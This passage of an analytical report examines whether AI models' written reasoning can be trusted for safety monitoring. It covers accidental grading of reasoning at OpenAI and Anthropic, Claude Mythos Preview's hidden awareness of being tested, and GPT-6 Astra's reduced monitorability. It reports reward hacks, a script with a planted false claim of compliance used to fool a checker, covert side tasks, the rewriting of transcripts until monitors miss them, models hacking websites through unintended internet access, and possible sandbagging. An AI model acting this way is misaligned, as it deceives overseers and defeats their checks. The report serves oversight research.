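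These cases would make up 1.5 percent of 0.1 percent of all trajectories, or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Even that small a share could be a lot of text, because training runs are enormous. If this one involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, about 150 million would have come from the penalised trajectories. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true scale, which the company treats as commercially sensitive.

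OpenAI's check of the grader was also too coarse to rule this out. The company compared a grader that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, including two whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood points out that if those two disagreed with each other 3 percent of the time, that normal variation would hide a 1 percent effect from seeing the reasoning. An agreement criterion that is too wide hides a small drift in the same way.

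OpenAI also replied that it had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and that all but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but noted that others might change faster. A reviewer could look for the rare remarks directly, but if a model makes one in every 1,000 runs, the reviewer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing any. The reviewer would also need to compare the model with a version from before the accident, because finding no remarks could mean that the model has no such goals.

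By nuclear standards, OpenAI could no longer presume the channel was healthy after the accident, so it needed a new basis for relying on it. Whether the steady score provides one depends on what the channel is used for. OpenAI's evidence is fairly strong for catching complicated harmful actions, because the model would probably still have to reason about them in writing to carry them out, and Redwood expects monitors to catch this about as well as before. But the evidence doesn't cover the fault that matters for showing that the model has no hidden goals, which is that the grading may have suppressed mentions of them. Redwood put the chance of this at perhaps 3 percent.

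The strength of the case also depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. Redwood found OpenAI's post very reasonable if readers assume the undisclosed details would support it, but not at all convincing if they assume OpenAI selected its evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for the fault, publishing it and letting critics see the draft, but outsiders still can't repeat the most important measurements.

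### Anthropic's exposed training episodes

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. The error was confined to three kinds of training task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

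Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. That error affected 8 percent of samples, so 100 inputs would have a 99.98 percent chance of including at least one exposed case. For the smaller error the chance is at most about 1 percent, so a developer would need a different check. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a transcript and seeing whether the reward changes. This tests whether the barrier between the reasoning and the grader works, and a developer can run it automatically on many transcripts.

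In the same article, Redwood cautiously praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. OpenAI then found that it, too, had accidentally exposed reasoning to grading. The episode shows that the absence of a reported fault is weak evidence when nobody outside the company can run the check.

Anthropic's best defence is that it did not rely heavily on the channel. It says in its risk update that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intent. It concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models", based mainly on the model's observed behaviour during training and in real use inside the company, tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and the company's security measures. An operator who cannot show that a channel works should not rely on it at all,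 and Anthropic came close to meeting that standard.

Anthropic still relies partly on the channel. It argues in part that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets in its reasoning, so monitors would probably notice a covert plan, but it acknowledges that the grading error may have affected this ability. In one test, the model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. That rate is still low, but grading would be expected to raise it. Greater capability could also have raised it without any grading, so the test does not show which caused the increase.

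Anthropic also tested one of its training monitors on realistic reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably detected about 90 percent of them. When Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts of the detected hacks once, detection rates fell, but every hack still exceeded the threshold for a severe problem. When it had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's explanations, about 40 percent fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the ten-round test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against these monitors. The result still suggests how quickly a good monitor can weaken once a model can adapt to it.

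### When internal measurements contradict the written reasoning

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a direct conflict between two checks of the model. It says that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, but its written reasoning gave no sign of this. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good results may not carry over to real use.

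The evidence came from an activation verbaliser, a tool that translates a model's activations into a short text description. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, and another model judged whether the descriptions mentioned a test.

The detailed results show that the headline figure refers to conversation branches rather than full transcripts. The model receives each branch as a separate conversation.

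| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns in behavioural tests | 7.6% showed awareness of a test, mostly unmentioned; another 9.4% were ambiguous |
| Conversation branches in those tests | 28.7% showed awareness that the model did not mention |
| Full test transcripts | A majority contained some internal sign of awareness |
| Turns in real coding work | About 0.3% showed internal signs of awareness |

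A longer conversation gives the verbaliser more chances to flag something. If each turn had an independent 7 percent chance of being flagged, about 30 percent of five-turn conversations would contain at least one flag. The high figure for full transcripts may also be inflated because some ended with a "debrief" that discussed the test more openly.

In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, and its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Both accounts could be accurate, since the model could have refused out of concern about proliferation and also noticed that the scenario looked staged.

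If the written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. Recognising a test takes few steps, so the model doesn't need to write them down, and Bürger and colleagues would expect the text to miss this kind of property. The verbaliser is a much better check for it, and it doesn't flag turns indiscriminately. In the coding work used as a control, it flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns.

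But coding sessions contain few dramatic scenes, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. Suppose the model registers a test in 10 percent of turns and mentions it in its reasoning in a fifth of those, and the verbaliser flags half of the turns in which the model has registered a test. If the false alarm rate is 0.3 percent, the model has registered a test in 94 percent of the flagged turns where its reasoning doesn't mention one. If the rate is 5 percent, that falls to 47 percent. The figures for all flagged turns, whether or not the reasoning mentions a test, are only slightly higher, at 95 and 53 percent.

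The verbaliser may also describe how the scene looks rather than what the model has concluded about it. Anthropic compared the verbaliser with a probe trained to separate prompts that mention a test from similar ones that do not. Their outputs were only weakly correlated, and the company called the probe somewhat noisy. Some transcripts triggered both strongly, which makes those cases more convincing, though the tools are not fully independent because they read the same activations.

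Anthropic also ran a more useful experiment, in which it weakened the internal patterns associated with tests in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour increased moderately, especially cooperation with people seeking to misuse the model, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that the patterns affect behaviour, as they would if the model was responding to signs of a test. Even with the patterns weakened, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally did.

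The internal measurement therefore deserves more weight than the silent reasoning as evidence of whether Mythos Preview recognised tests, although the exact rate is uncertain. Neither check is the best evidence of whether the model is safe in ordinary use. For that, Anthropic relies mainly on monitored use by its own staff, where the model is doing real work and there is no test to recognise. This is strong evidence for common situations but weaker for rare or extreme ones, which may never come up in a few weeks of office use.

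A model's actions can sometimes settle a conflict between its written reasoning and the verbaliser's description of its activations. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used them and added an unused variable to its script stating that it had not. Its reasoning did not mention trying to mislead, but the verbaliser described the variable as a trick to get past a checker. The script supports that description, because the statement was false and had no other obvious use. A monitor that compared the script with the instructions could have caught the false statement without the reasoning or the activations.

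### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Four months later, Anthropic published a broader risk report covering events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi gives a detailed second-hand account of it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Much of the report's argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. As evidence, it cites tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of the text, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moment to act. The company acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

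These tests could fail in the same way as the monitors they support. A model that was good at hiding things might also hide that ability, and so pass both the tests and the monitors. Anthropic responded to a version of this objection in April. It argued that the results of its secret-keeping tests had changed plausibly from one model to the next, and that a model would have needed great precision to fake that trend without leaving any trace in its reasoning. This makes deliberate underperformance unlikely, but the argument still depends partly on finding no trace in the text. On two other tests, the older Opus 4.6 surprisingly did better than Mythos Preview.

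The report also argues that Anthropic's monitoring would probably notice serious misbehaviour. Thezvi objects that the company had overlooked 141,006 cases in which models had unintended internet access during an evaluation, including three in which they hacked real websites. It found them only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. These cases show that monitoring can miss conspicuous behaviour, though they do not show that the models were hiding anything. Anthropic thought its arguments supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" to allow for the uncertainty, which was sensible because so much depended on one claim.

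### The lower score of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's own evaluations found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over “unchecked alien intelligence”*. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the decrease. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

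OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the company encouraged the model to evade monitoring. The OpenAI system card concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a measure of how well a model can control its own reasoning text rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra.

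The cause is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. That could reduce how much the model needs to write. But the experts Fortune spoke to were mainly worried about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

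OpenAI gives several reasons for using the model anyway. In its safety overview, it says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In its alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. If all this holds, a model that is harder to monitor could still cause less harm because it would misbehave less often.

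This is a reasonable argument about overall risk, but it doesn't show that the channel works. Like a reactor channel, the monitor works only if it would respond to the dangerous event. The adversarial tests come closer to showing this than the model's good behaviour elsewhere does. The drop in the developer's own score is also stronger evidence than the steady score after the grading accident, because these evaluations tend to miss narrow damage but this time detected a broad change.

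A degraded channel can still be useful. In an invented example, the monitor used to catch 90 percent of misbehaviour and now catches 50 percent, while its false alarm rate stays at 1 percent. Its score falls from 0.89 to about 0.50.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An alert multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by | 90 | 50 |
| A pass multiplies the odds of good behaviour by | 9.9 | 2.0 |

An alert is still strong evidence and worth investigating, but a pass is now much weaker evidence than it was. The developer should therefore no longer treat clean reasoning as a reason to give the model more freedom.

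Gizmodo reports that OpenAI promised to deploy its new model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. This could catch more of the misbehaviour that still shows in the text, particularly if some of the model's work previously went unread, but it can't recover reasoning the model no longer writes down. Limits on what the model may access, and monitors that compare its actions with independent records, would still work even if the chain of thought revealed nothing.

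OpenAI's December results suggest another option, which is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model is easier to monitor and can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, but the extra reasoning takes more computing power. OpenAI calls the lost performance a monitorability tax. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it did, and reading its new reasoning as well as its answers, also improved detection in preliminary tests. Neither method has an established record on a model like Astra, so OpenAI would first have to check that the score recovers. In the meantime, it could use an older model with a better score for work where a missed warning could do serious harm.
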